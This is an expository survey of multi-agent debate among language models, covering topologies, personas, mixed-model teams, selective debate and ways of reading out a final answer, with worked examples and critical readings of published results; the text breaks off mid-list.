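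Longer debates can fail because agents lose track of the text. Du and colleagues observed that agents in long debates paid attention mostly to the latest responses. Tillmann also describes "problem drift", in which the discussion gradually moves away from the original question. The observations about lost text come from 2023 models, and models that handle long texts better may cope with larger debates.

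A program can also end each debate when further rounds look pointless, instead of fixing the number in advance. *HCP-MAD* (2026) does this with two agents. The debate ends if they agree. It also ends if each agent keeps repeating its own answer or if the two keep swapping answers with each other, because another round is unlikely to help. In these last two cases, the system moves the question to a separate stage that uses more computation. *HCP-MAD* also finds that adding agents to the debate uses substantially more tokens for little extra accuracy.

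### Making agents stubborn or agreeable

How quickly a debate ends depends partly on the wording of the prompt. Du and colleagues compared two prompts. One asked each agent for an updated response "based off the opinion of other agents". The other told each agent to use those opinions "as additional advice", which gives more weight to the agent's own answer. With the second prompt, the agents took longer to agree but were more often right at the end.

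This is probably because agents that give way at once discard whatever was correct in their own work. In the treasure-chest problem, agent 2 would have spoiled the result if it had adopted 225 in round 1. Du and colleagues found their agents rather agreeable by default, and suggest that this comes from training models to follow instructions and please human raters. But if agents never change their answers, the debate gives the same result as a vote on their first answers and takes longer.

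### Full texts or summaries

Motger and colleagues reviewed 151 debate designs. Agents receive each other's texts unchanged in 86.1% of them and summarized in 10.6%. Full texts preserve every step another agent might check, but they are long and often repetitive. If two of three agents give much the same argument, the third has to read it twice. *S²-MAD* (2025) tries to avoid this repetition by having each agent decide whether it needs to take part in an exchange.

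Summaries give agents less to read, and they also raised accuracy in Du and colleagues' tests, but they can leave out the step on which the answer depends. In the treasure-chest debate, a summary containing only "595" would not have shown agent 1 how to correct its count of rubies. As a compromise, some systems pass full texts within small groups and summaries between groups.

Agents can also debate by exchanging embeddings instead of words. In CIPHER, a method that Motger and colleagues describe, an agent averages the embeddings of the possible tokens at each step, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one token. It sends these averages to the other agents, which keeps some of the uncertainty that ordinary text loses. CIPHER's developers report gains of 0.5% to 5% over debate in words, but people can't read the messages, and the method requires access to the models' internals.

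### Who reads whom

In Du and colleagues' procedure, every agent reads every other agent's text. The same is true of 72.2% of the designs in Motger and colleagues' review, including debates between two agents. The table shows some alternatives for a group of six. The last column gives the number of times one agent reads another's text in a round.

| Pattern | Who reads whom | Readings per round |
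|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Everyone reads everyone else | 30 |
| Ring | Each agent reads its two neighbours | 12 |
| Two groups of three | Each agent reads the rest of its group | 12 |
| Star | One central agent reads all the others, and they read only it | 10 |
| Chain | Each agent reads the one before it | 5 |

A chain takes little compute, but an early mistake can pass all the way down it. A star depends heavily on its central agent. In a ring, an argument takes several rounds to reach the opposite side, so good and bad answers both spread slowly. If all the agents write at the same time, no answer comes first. If they take turns, later speakers have more to work with, but the first speaker may influence everyone else.

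Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, tested how many of these links a debate needs. They gave six GPT-3.5 agents 100 questions about linear equations and 100 from GSM8K. To reduce the effect of luck, they used the same opening answers for every pattern of links.

| Other agents that each agent reads | Linear equations | GSM8K | Input tokens saved |
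|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (fully connected) | 64.0% ± 1.4 | 84.5% ± 1.5 | – |
| 4 | 67.5% ± 2.0 | 83.5% ± 0.5 | 15% and 13% |
| 3 | 63.0% ± 1.8 | 86.5% ± 1.5 | 29% and 29% |
| 2 (ring) | 66.0% ± 2.3 | 84.5% ± 0.8 | 42% and 44% |

Using fewer links clearly reduces token use, since a ring used over 40% fewer input tokens than the full network and scored at least as well on both tests. The evidence that fewer links improve accuracy is much weaker. The best pattern on one test was the worst on the other, and the error margins cover only how much the debates varied after the same opening answers, not the larger uncertainty from using only 100 questions.

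Li and colleagues offer two reasons why an agent might do just as well with less to read. The first comes from a test on three GSM8K questions, in which they showed an agent between two and five solutions, some right and some wrong. More solutions made a right answer more likely on an easy question, where most agents are right, but misled the agent more often on a hard one, where most are wrong. The second is that agents with fewer links took longer to agree, which leaves more time for a correction, since agents rarely change their answers after everyone agrees. Three questions are too few to be conclusive, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of which pattern of links is best.

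The choice of central agent may matter when the agents differ. Li and colleagues connected one GPT-3.5 agent and five copies of Mistral 7B in a star and had them predict which of two replies people had judged less harmful, a task on which Mistral 7B was the weaker model. The group scored 67.0% with GPT-3.5 at the centre and 65.8% with it at the edge. The gap is small, but a plausible explanation is that GPT-3.5's answer reached all the other agents in one round from the centre, while from the edge it first had to go through a weaker agent.

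More elaborate systems choose the links for each task, or remove links that seem unhelpful during the debate. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) questions whether this is worth the trouble. It instead sends each agent the texts of a few different peers chosen at random, and reports that this makes sparse debates more cost-efficient. Anyone proposing a more elaborate system should at least show that it does better than random links.

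### Giving one agent the job of disagreeing

When copies of a model share a mistake, they may have nothing to argue about. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in models that review their own work. A model that is confident in an answer rarely produces new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. The paper's solution is a judged debate in which one agent has to oppose the other.

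The affirmative agent answers first. The negative agent's prompt tells it to disagree and to give its own reasons and answer. The two take turns, each reading the whole debate so far. After each round a third agent, the judge, decides whether they have found the right solution. If the judge has not accepted a solution after three rounds, it picks an answer from what they have written.

Liang and colleagues give the example of a circle that rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. It makes four revolutions, three because the larger circumference is three times as long and one more because it goes around a circle. GPT-3.5 gave the tempting answer of three, and repeated it after checking its own work. In the debate, the negative agent pointed out the extra turn, and the judge accepted four.

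On 200 such trick questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% when it reviewed its own answers, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with a debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% alone. Debate got 15 more questions right than the vote, which is encouraging but not conclusive with only 200 questions. Liang and colleagues also chose problems on which the first idea is usually wrong, which gives an advantage to an agent told to reject it. On ordinary questions, where the first answer is usually right, the same agent would usually be defending a wrong one.

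Too much opposition hurt results even on tasks chosen to favour it. In translation tests with ambiguous Chinese sentences, agents did worse when they had to disagree on every point than when the prompt asked for a moderate level of disagreement. Most debates ended after one round, and forcing them to continue lowered the quality of the translations. Human raters also scored the translations lower as debaters were added, from 3.69 out of 5 with two debaters to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. Liang and colleagues read a sample of the debates and found that agents in the larger groups tended to forget each other's points.

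### Mixture-of-Agents

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) proposes a close relative of debate, in which later models rewrite the work of earlier ones. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025), a study of its robustness, describes the procedure in terms of layers:

1. Several models, called proposers, answer the question independently.
2. In the next layer, each model reads the question and all the proposers' answers and writes an improved answer.
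3. Further layers can repeat this step with the answers from the layer before.
4. The last layer has only one model, the aggregator, which reads the latest answers and writes the final one.

With three models in each of the first two layers and one aggregator, Mixture-of-Agents generates seven responses per question. If the same three models fill both layers, the first two steps are almost identical to rounds 0 and 1 of a fully connected debate, and differ mostly in what the models are asked to do. A model in Mixture-of-Agents combines the answers it receives. It has no earlier position to defend, and no other model replies to it. Motger and colleagues exclude this kind of one-way feedback from their definition of debate.

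The aggregator also provides a way to turn several long texts into one, which debate does not. It can combine a fact from one answer with an explanation from another, which voting or selecting a single answer cannot do. The original paper tested this on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model compares responses to everyday requests. Having the aggregator write a new answer did significantly better than having the same model pick the best proposal.

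The aggregator may not keep the best parts. *VeriMoA* (2025), which adapts the method to designing computer chips, points out that a good solution can be lost from one layer to the next if a model misreads it or adds something made up. It also cites evidence that the quality of the proposers matters more than their diversity. This has led to a version called Self-MoA, in which a single strong model writes all the proposals.

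### Debating only when it might help

Debating every question uses many tokens on questions that one agent would have answered correctly. Selective debate starts with an attempt that uses few tokens and continues only if there are signs that the answer may be wrong. In the earlier example of three agents writing 500 tokens per response, the two rounds of revision account for 3,000 of the 4,500 tokens written. If only a quarter of the questions go on to a debate, the average falls to 1,500 + 0.25 × 3,000 = 2,250 tokens per question, half as many as when every question is debated. The effect on accuracy depends on how well the system picks the questions to debate.

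Yoa and colleagues base the choice on confidence. In their system, LASE, a leader agent first answers alone. A program then checks the probabilities the model assigned when it generated the final answer. If any token had a low probability, or the probabilities were spread widely over the alternatives, the program treats the answer as uncertain and asks another agent to look for errors. The leader then revises its answer. If the new answer is still uncertain, a further agent offers help and the leader revises again; otherwise the process stops. The leader never reads more than one other agent at a time. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per question on MATH-500.

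| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0%, 700 tokens | 73.0%, 1,000 tokens |
| Vote among seven | 86.4%, 5,200 tokens | 73.8%, 7,300 tokens |
| Debate among three | 74.8%, 11,800 tokens | 73.8%, 16,100 tokens |
| LASE | 87.2%, 1,100 tokens | 74.2%, 1,800 tokens |

LASE used about a tenth as many tokens as the full debate and no more than a quarter as many as the vote. It solved only four more problems out of 500 than the vote with Gemini and two more with GPT-4.1-mini, so the reduction in tokens is the more important result. The GPT-4.1-mini scores may be unreliable, because the model alone scored 79.8% on a set of only the hardest MATH problems, higher than its score on the mixed set. This suggests a problem with how the answers were requested or marked.

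A system that debates only uncertain answers will leave confident errors uncorrected. Yoa and colleagues found that answers in the lowest confidence group were right 50.9% of the time and those in the highest group 85.5%, so about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong.

Disagreement is a simpler signal, and it works with models that return only text. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) took three votes on each question and started a debate only if all three differed. They tested two models, each with about eight billion parameters, on 300 questions that require combining several facts. With Llama 3.1, the rule sent 25% of the questions to debate and scored 45.0%, compared with 43.7% for the better of always voting and always debating. With Ministral 3, it sent 31% to debate and scored 50.7%, compared with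 49.0%. Neither gain was statistically significant. A perfect choice between voting and debating would have gained 12.3 points with Llama 3.1 and 9.0 points with Ministral 3.

The Llama results show why the rule gained so little. When all three votes differed, the rule started a debate, which corrected 16 answers and spoiled only two, so debating those questions was worthwhile. But debate could have corrected 47 answers, and in the other 31 cases the rule didn't start one because at least two votes agreed on the same wrong answer. The vote was unanimous in 17 of those cases. (Hu and colleagues' abstract describes all 31 as unanimous, which doesn't match their breakdown.) Debating every question with a unanimous vote wouldn't have helped, because debate would have corrected those 17 answers but spoiled 18 right ones.

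*iMAD* (2025) uses a trained classifier instead of a fixed rule to decide whether to start a debate. A single agent answers and criticises its own answer, and the classifier decides based on signs of hesitation in the text. iMAD scored up to 13.5% higher than a single agent reasoning step by step. On OKVQA, a set of questions about images, it also did better than DOWN, which relies on confidence and hardly improved on one agent. On MMLU, the debates iMAD started corrected errors on 3.4% of the questions, but it skipped another 3.5% on which a debate would have helped.

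## Choosing the models that debate

A debate needs disagreement, and the choice of agents largely determines how often they disagree. The simplest group consists of copies of one model, whose answers differ only because of random sampling. Personas add different instructions for each copy, such as telling one to be a doctor and another to be a mathematician. A mixed group uses different models, trained on different data with different methods.

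In theory, each of these steps makes the agents' errors less correlated. But a mixed group that debates can beat its average member and still do worse than its best member alone, or than a vote among the same models, so whether these steps make debate worthwhile depends on which of these it is compared with.

### Copies of one model

Copies of the same model disagree mainly on questions where the model is unsure. If a model gives the same wrong answer in nine runs out of ten, three copies will all start with that answer 73% of the time, and in those cases none of them will argue against it.

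Running the copies at different temperatures doesn't help. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open-weight models, most of them small. They compared voting among samples all drawn at temperature 1.0 with voting among samples drawn at temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0. Varying the temperature lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points, which is within the range of chance.

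Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer a theory of why groups of similar models get stuck. They suppose that a model infers an underlying idea, or latent concept, from the text in its prompt, and then writes an answer that fits the concept. A misconception is a tendency to infer a particular wrong concept. When an agent has read n texts from the previous round, the weight it gives to a concept θ is proportional to

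P(θ) × P(question | θ) × P(text₁ | θ) × … × P(textₙ | θ)

An agent working alone would use only the first two factors, and each text it reads adds another. Suppose an agent alone favours the right concept by 4 to 1, and a text with a certain wrong answer is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. After one such text the odds are 2 to 1. After three they are 1 to 2, and after ten they are 1 to 256. If the ten texts come from copies that all made the same mistake for the same reason, they contain little more evidence than one text, but the formula still multiplies in a factor for each.

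Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of copies of a model grows, the chance that a round changes the agents' most likely concept approaches zero. If enough texts share a concept, it alone determines the next answers, regardless of the question or the minority's texts. They also prove that expected accuracy at the end of a debate falls as more agents share a misconception. Adding models from other developers may not help, because their training data overlap.

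The theory simplifies a lot. Two of these results concern very large groups, while most debates have only a few agents. The theory also assumes that a text affects an agent only through the concept the agent infers, but in the treasure-chest debate, agent 1 adopted just one step of agent 2's solution. Real majorities are also easier to overturn than the theorems might suggest. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, groups of copies overturned 42.9% of the wrong majorities they started with.

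One of Estornell and Liu's remedies, diversity pruning, works without changing the models. After each round, a program uses sentence embeddings to pick the few responses that differ most from one another, and passes only those on to the next round. If at least half the agents share a misconception, this lowers the chance that the debate ends with the resulting wrong answer. But pruning can't distinguish a shared mistake from a shared correct answer. If five agents are right for the same reason and one is wrong, it discards some of the correct responses and probably keeps the wrong one.

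The wording of the question can also mislead every copy in the same way. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), which builds on the same theory, traces this to leading prompts that make some concepts seem more likely from the start. Its method combines several versions of one model's inference, each biased differently, instead of running a debate. The paper reports that this does at least as well as debate between copies and uses a fraction of the computation.

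### Copies with personas

In an early sign that personas might help, accuracy on MMLU rose from 71.1% to 74.2% when Du and colleagues gave their debating agents different personas. If that test had 100 questions, like their arithmetic and GSM8K tests, the gain is only about three questions. They also compared debate with different personas only to debate without them, so the result doesn't show whether a vote among the same personas would have done as well.

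*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) did make that comparison, with Qwen2.5-7B. For GSM8K, the agents were a general assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. For the professional medicine questions in MMLU, the roles included a doctor and a psychologist. The table gives the best result from nine versions of debate, which differed in length and in which agents saw which others' answers.

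| | GSM8K, no personas | GSM8K, personas | Medicine, no personas | Medicine, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, average | 87.1% | 80.5% | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| Majority vote | 94.0% | 93.7% | 79.4% | 82.4% |
| Best debate | 90.3% | 89.0% | 81.6% | 84.2% |

Persona debate beat the persona vote on medicine, by 84.2% to 82.4%, but lost to it on GSM8K, by 89.0% to 93.7%. The medicine scores are consistent with a test of 272 questions, which would mean debate got five more right than the vote. That difference is too small to show that debate is better, though all six versions of debate without a central agent beat the vote on medicine. Adding personas had already improved the vote by eight questions, so personas contributed more of the gain than debate did.

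Personas may also make the agents' errors less correlated. On GSM8K, they lowered the average agent's accuracy by almost seven points but the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 points, as one would expect if the extra mistakes fell on different questions. But one very inaccurate persona, outvoted by the other four, would produce the same pattern, and Choi and colleagues don't directly report how much the agents' errors overlap.

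Ferreira and colleagues tested whether the variety of the personas matters. They wrote 50 deliberately odd personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles and a Soviet-era bureaucrat, and measured how similar they were in each model's own embeddings. For each model, they picked 11 of the 19,600 possible trios, ranging from the most alike to the most different, and compared their debates with debates between copies of the model without personas.

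The most similar trios did worst, losing 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. The most varied trios still lost 2.7, 1.3 and 4.4 points. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that small models lose accuracy when they play any role, and that varying the roles recovers some of it. They suggest that similar personas lead all the agents to make the same errors, while varied ones lead them to make different errors. But their data do little to support this explanation, because agents with varied personas disagreed no more often in round 0 than agents with similar ones.

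These results are compatible with the gain on medical questions, since a doctor has more reason to know medicine than a bureaucrat does, and Ferreira and colleagues did not test roles chosen to suit the task. The effect also differed greatly between models. On arithmetic, the most varied personas cut the debate score of Ministral-3-8B from 96% to 54% but raised that of phi-4 from 66% to 93%. More capable models generally lost less. With Llama-4-Scout, the largest of the 23, persona debate beat a vote of the same size on MMLU, by 87% to 83%, and on CommonsenseQA, by 91% to 89%. Anyone who wants to use personas should therefore test them on the model and task they have in mind.

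### Different models

Different models have different knowledge, which gives more reason to expect their errors to differ. But the difference is limited. In Kohli's test, nine models from seven developers counted as only about two independent votes.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) make the most cited case for mixing models in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*. Their only change to four existing debate systems was to pick GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B at random each time an agent had to write, so an agent could switch models between rounds. The table gives average accuracy over nine tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

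| Debate system | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama-3.1-70B only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' procedure | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe these as gains of 2.7% to 8.2%, measured relative to the average of the two single-model debates. Someone with access to both models would use the better one, GPT-4o-mini. Compared with GPT-4o-mini alone, mixing the models gained about two points in the first two systems, gained almost nothing in ChatEval, and lost 1.7 points in AgentVerse. Most of the benefit came from questions that one model's debate could solve and the other's could not.

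Zhang and colleagues did not run a vote by the same pair of models, so their results don't show how much of any gain came from debating and how much from having two models. They did test self-consistency with each model alone. On the seven tests where voting was possible, GPT-4o-mini's vote averaged 80.4%, slightly above the 80.0% of the mixed version of Du and colleagues' debate. That comparison is a little unfair to debate, because the voting agents were told to reason step by step and the debating agents weren't. With the same instruction, the mixed debate averaged 82.1% and beat GPT-4o-mini's vote on six of the seven tests. This is the paper's best evidence for mixing models, though a mixed vote might have done just as well. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, a paper from January 2026, also argues for diversity and for attention to the agents' confidence.

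Ferreira and colleagues made the missing comparison between debate and voting. They sorted 19 of their models into strong, middling and weak, and formed 80 teams of three from different model families. Each team debated for an opening round and two rounds of revision, producing nine responses. They compared each debate with a vote among nine independent responses, three from each member.

Debate averaged 88.4% over four tests, and voting averaged 89.4%. Debate did better in only 83 of the 320 combinations of team and test, and the difference was about the same on a second set of questions. In larger groups, with four models and five agents, debate and voting were about equal. Debate clearly beat voting in one case, on MMLU, when the weakest of the four models took part twice. That was one of 20 such comparisons across team types and tests, so it isn't strong evidence for debate.

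Mixed teams did correct themselves more often in debate, overturning 63.7% of their wrong opening majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. But the vote counted nine independent answers, while the debate began with three and used the other six responses for revisions. The extra answers helped at least as much as the corrections.

The strength of the members mattered far more than their variety:

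| Team | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| One strong, two weak | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Three middling | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| Three weak | 75.6% | 76.7% |

Ferreira and colleagues also scored single models on the same four tests. The eight strong models averaged 90.5% alone, and the best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 93.0%. Three strong models together did slightly better than that. A strong model did worse with two weak ones than alone, by about three points in a debate and one in a vote. In a debate among three copies of itself, Qwen3.5-27B scored 94.5%, above the average for three different strong models, but the comparison favors it because it was picked as the best of eight after the scores were known.

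Results from Self-MoA, the single-model version of Mixture-of-Agents, support a similar conclusion. Merging repeated outputs from one strong model worked better than merging outputs from several models. This compares the mixture with its best member, but only when an aggregator merges the outputs, so it doesn't show how a mixed vote or a mixed debate would compare. Pappu and colleagues (2026) also found that teams perform worse than their best member.

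Weak models can gain more from being combined. In 19 combinations of team and test, Ferreira and colleagues' weak and middling teams beat their best member's single answer by at least ten points on knowledge questions. In those cases, debate gained 13.5 points on average and the vote gained 16.4. Some of this gain probably comes from taking more samples rather than from mixing models. For example, Llama-3.2-3B scored 17% on MMLU with a single answer, which is below chance, but 45% with a vote among nine of its own answers. A fairer test would have compared each team with a vote among the same number of answers from its best member.

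### Measuring overlap on a trial set

Testing two models on questions with known answers shows whether they complement each other. Each model answers every question alone. For each pair, the tester then counts the questions that both models got right, only the first got right, only the second got right, and both got wrong. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its possible partners are B, with 78 right, and C, with 74.

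| | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 74 | 60 |
| Only A right | 6 | 20 |
| Only the partner right | 4 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 6 |
| Yule's Q | 0.96 | 0.13 |

Yule's Q summarizes the overlap in one number:

Q = (both right × both wrong − only A × only partner) / (both right × both wrong + only A × only partner)

It is 0 if the two models' mistakes are independent, and close to 1 if the models nearly always fail together. For A and B it is (74 × 16 − 6 × 4) / (74 × 16 + 6 × 4) = 1,160/1,208, or 0.96. B is more accurate than C but can correct only 4 of A's 20 mistakes, while C can correct 14. The correlation ρ used for the effective number of votes, calculated from the same counts, is 0.70 for A and B and 0.05 for A and C.

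C also brings more opportunities for A to abandon a right answer. Suppose that a debate leaves agreed answers alone, and settles a share r of the disagreements correctly. The number of right answers is then

- for A and B: 74 + 10r
- for A and C: 60 + 34r

If r is 80%, a debate between A and C gets 87 questions right and one between A and B gets 82. If r is 50%, they get 77 and 79, both below the 80 that A gets alone. C is the better partner for A when r is above 58%. To beat A alone, a debate between A and C has to settle more than 20 of their 34 disagreements correctly, or 59%, because always siding with A would settle 20 correctly. You can estimate r by running the debate on just the 34 questions where one model is right and the other is wrong, but the estimate will be rough with so few questions.

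The table counts all shared failures together, but the last count is worth splitting by whether the two models gave the same wrong answer. If their answers differed, they at least have something to debate, but if both gave the same one, a third agent with the right answer will be outnumbered.

*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) turns this kind of measurement into a method for selecting teams. For each candidate team, it calculates:

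1. the members' average accuracy on the trial questions;
2. how little their errors overlap, as 1 minus the average Yule's Q over all pairs;
3. how much their probabilities for the answer options differ, which can reveal similar preferences even when only one model is wrong.

The score is a weighted sum of the three measures on a common scale, with weights of 1 for accuracy, 0.13 for error overlap and 0.05 for the difference in probabilities. A program starts a team with one model and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. It does this from every possible starting model and keeps the best team. The third measure requires token probabilities, but the other two need only the answers.

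The researchers chose teams of three from 11 models with seven to nine billion parameters, using up to 1,068 trial questions per test. When a rule trained on those questions combined their answers, the selected teams averaged 75.5% on seven multiple-choice tests. Teams selected for accuracy alone averaged 74.7%, and random teams averaged 71.9%. Most of the improvement over random teams came from picking accurate models, and measuring overlap added 0.8 points. The experiments combined answers that the models gave independently, so they don't show whether the selected teams would debate well.

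Eleven models can form 165 different teams of three, so the score of the best team on a small trial set will be partly due to luck. *Which Models Work Well Together?* reduces this problem by averaging the overlap between models across tests, and it measures the final scores on separate questions. A team meant for debate also needs to be tested on new questions and compared with both its best member alone and a vote among its members.

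## Getting one answer out: vote, consensus or judge

A debate ends with several texts, but the person who asked the question usually wants one answer. The rule that turns the texts into an answer is called the readout. Tillmann found three main readouts in use: a majority vote, a consensus among the agents, and a decision by a judge. Some systems instead weight each vote by the agent's confidence, or have a model write a new text based on all the others.

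These readouts can give different answers even when the texts are the same. Suppose five agents have debated how many leap years there were from 1896 to 1912, including both of those years. Years divisible by four are leap years, but a century year also has to be divisible by 400. That rules out 1900, so the right answer is four: 1896, 1904, 1908 and 1912. The agents finish with these texts:

| Agent | Answer | Reasoning | Stated confidence |
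|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Counts every fourth year from 1896 | 60% |
| B | 5 | Counts every fourth year from 1896 | 60% |
| C | 5 | Counts every fourth year, and mentions that Russia had a leap day in 1900 because it still used the Julian calendar | 70% |
| D | 3 | Divides the 16 years from 1896 to 1912 by four, then subtracts one for 1900 | 99% |
| E | 4 | Lists the four years and explains why 1900 isn't one of them | 80% |

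Depending on the readout, the system could return any of the following:

| Readout | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5 |
| Unanimous consensus | No answer yet |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 5 or 3, depending on the weights |
| New text by another model | 4 in the Gregorian calendar, 5 in the Julian |
| Judge | 4, if the judge checks the reasoning |

The majority vote is wrong because three agents made the same mistake.

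A consensus rule sends the agents back to debate until enough of them agree. If the rule requires more than half, the program accepts an answer once five agents agree on it. If it requires two-thirds or all of them, the debate continues. If the agents never agree, the designer can have the program fall back on a vote or give no answer, which may be better when a mistake would have serious consequences. Tillmann warns that "consensus" doesn't always mean the same thing from one paper to another, and that it is sometimes hard to distinguish from a majority vote.

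A model that writes a new text can combine agent E's rule with agent C's remark about Russia. The result is arguably more useful than any of the five agents' replies. But a benchmark with single-number answers might count it as wrong, and the model can also add mistakes of its own, as some aggregators did in Mixture-of-Agents.

A judge could pick four after checking the reasoning, but it could also pick three because agent D sounds sure, or five because most agents agree on it. A panel of models can also act as the judge. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) have several models debate their verdicts until they all agree, with a majority vote if they never do. They prove that this beats a vote on the opening verdicts, but the proof assumes that at least one model starts with sound reasoning, so it doesn't cover cases where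 the whole panel shares a mistake.

When a question has a right answer, the best method for choosing a debate's final answer is the one that chooses correctly most often. Tillmann argues that no such method can be optimal, citing Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no way of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. But the theorem is about preferences, where there is no right answer to find.

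### How much confidence should count

For questions with two possible answers, statisticians know the best weights if the agents make their mistakes independently. An agent that is right with probability p should get the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. A 90% agent therefore outweighs five 60% agents that disagree with it. If the program used the percentages themselves as weights, the 90% agent would count only one and a half times as much as a 60% agent, and two 60% agents would outvote it.

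Weighting votes by raw confidence makes little difference in the leap-year example either. Five gets 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.90, three gets 0.99 and four gets 0.80, so five wins, as it does in a plain vote.

*ReConcile* (2023), which describes a debate among different models, reports that models tend to state high confidence in almost everything, so their raw confidence does little to separate good answers from bad ones. ReConcile therefore converts each stated confidence to an adjusted weight before adding up the votes. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the weighted vote did better than both a majority vote and the most confident agent's answer.

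Adjusted weights can also make things worse. Suppose a program gives a weight of 1 to confidence of at least 95%, 0.5 to confidence from 80% to 94%, and 0.2 to anything lower. In the leap-year example, the answer five now gets 0.6, four gets 0.5 and three gets 1, so a wrong answer wins on agent D's vote alone. The logarithmic rule is even more sensitive to overconfidence. If an agent claims 99% confidence but is right only 75% of the time, it gets a weight of 4.60 when it should get 1.10. A later section discusses whether agents' stated confidence is accurate enough for this.

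### Seven decision rules compared

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven decision rules with the same models and questions. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with an expert persona, took turns speaking. Under the three consensus rules, each agent stated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate ended when more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents agreed, depending on the rule.

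The other four rules used votes. The agents debated for three rounds and then voted on their final solutions, and an agent could vote for another agent's solution. Depending on the rule, each agent cast one vote, ranked the solutions, divided up to 25 points among them, or approved as many as it liked. Approval voting worked badly because the agents approved almost everything. On MMLU, 59% of debates with approval voting reached the last round without a winner.

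The table gives average scores for the other three voting rules and the three consensus rules. It also includes the larger Llama 3 70B and a single agent reasoning step by step.

| Test | 8B: one agent | 8B: vote | 8B: consensus | 70B: one agent | 70B: vote | 70B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
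| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues class the first three tests as knowledge and the other three as reasoning. With the 8B model, consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on the knowledge tests, but voting was 13.2 points better on the reasoning tests. They suggest that consensus catches factual errors because several agents have to accept each statement, while voting lets agents explore different lines of reasoning. They recommend choosing the rule to suit the task.

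The results for the 70B model support this advice much less. Consensus's average advantage on knowledge tasks falls to 0.7 points, and voting does better on MMLU. The 26-point gap on MuSR disappears. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute that gap to the 8B model's failure to follow the MuSR prompt when it worked alone or under a consensus rule, so the gap had little to do with how the agents reached a decision. On StrategyQA, voting and consensus perform almost the same with either model.

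That leaves SQuAD 2.0, where voting leads by about 13 points with both models. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage. With the 8B model, consensus recognised those better but did much worse on the answerable ones. The evidence for voting on reasoning tasks therefore comes mostly from one reading comprehension test.

The decision rule also changed how long the agents debated. Debates with a vote lasted 3.38 rounds on average, and debates that required consensus lasted 1.42. Consensus therefore takes less compute, but the experiment compared different amounts of debate as well as different rules. With the 70B model, one agent working alone did better than debate under either kind of rule on four of the six tests.

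How the agents produced their answers often mattered more than how the program chose between them. In the standard version, the second agent read the first agent's draft before answering and often just improved on that draft. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points when all three agents started by writing independent drafts, and by 7.4 points when they saw only the solutions from the previous round, much as in Du and colleagues' procedure.

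Kaesberg and colleagues also asked agents to check the group's final answer and replace it if they disagreed. The agents rejected 75% of the wrong answers the researchers had planted as a test. But when they replaced the group's real answers, accuracy didn't improve, and on the reasoning tests the new answers were worse in 3% of cases. A planted wrong answer is probably easier to spot than a mistake that remains after a debate.

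### How a checker can save a minority answer

A vote doesn't use agent E's reasons, but a checker (a person, model or program) can. In the leap-year example, the checker can look up the rule for century years, go through agent E's list, and find that agent D's division leaves out one of the end years.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Debate Helps* that a debate can beat a vote only if at least one agent proposes the right answer and the group recognises it even if most agents disagree with it. They call the first condition proposal supply and the second verification-aware readout. In such a readout, an answer can gain weight from evidence that it is right as well as from the number of agents who support it.

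They keep track of this by comparing the end of the debate with a vote on the opening answers. In one of their experiments, four agents debated 300 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU:

- The opening vote got 217 questions right.
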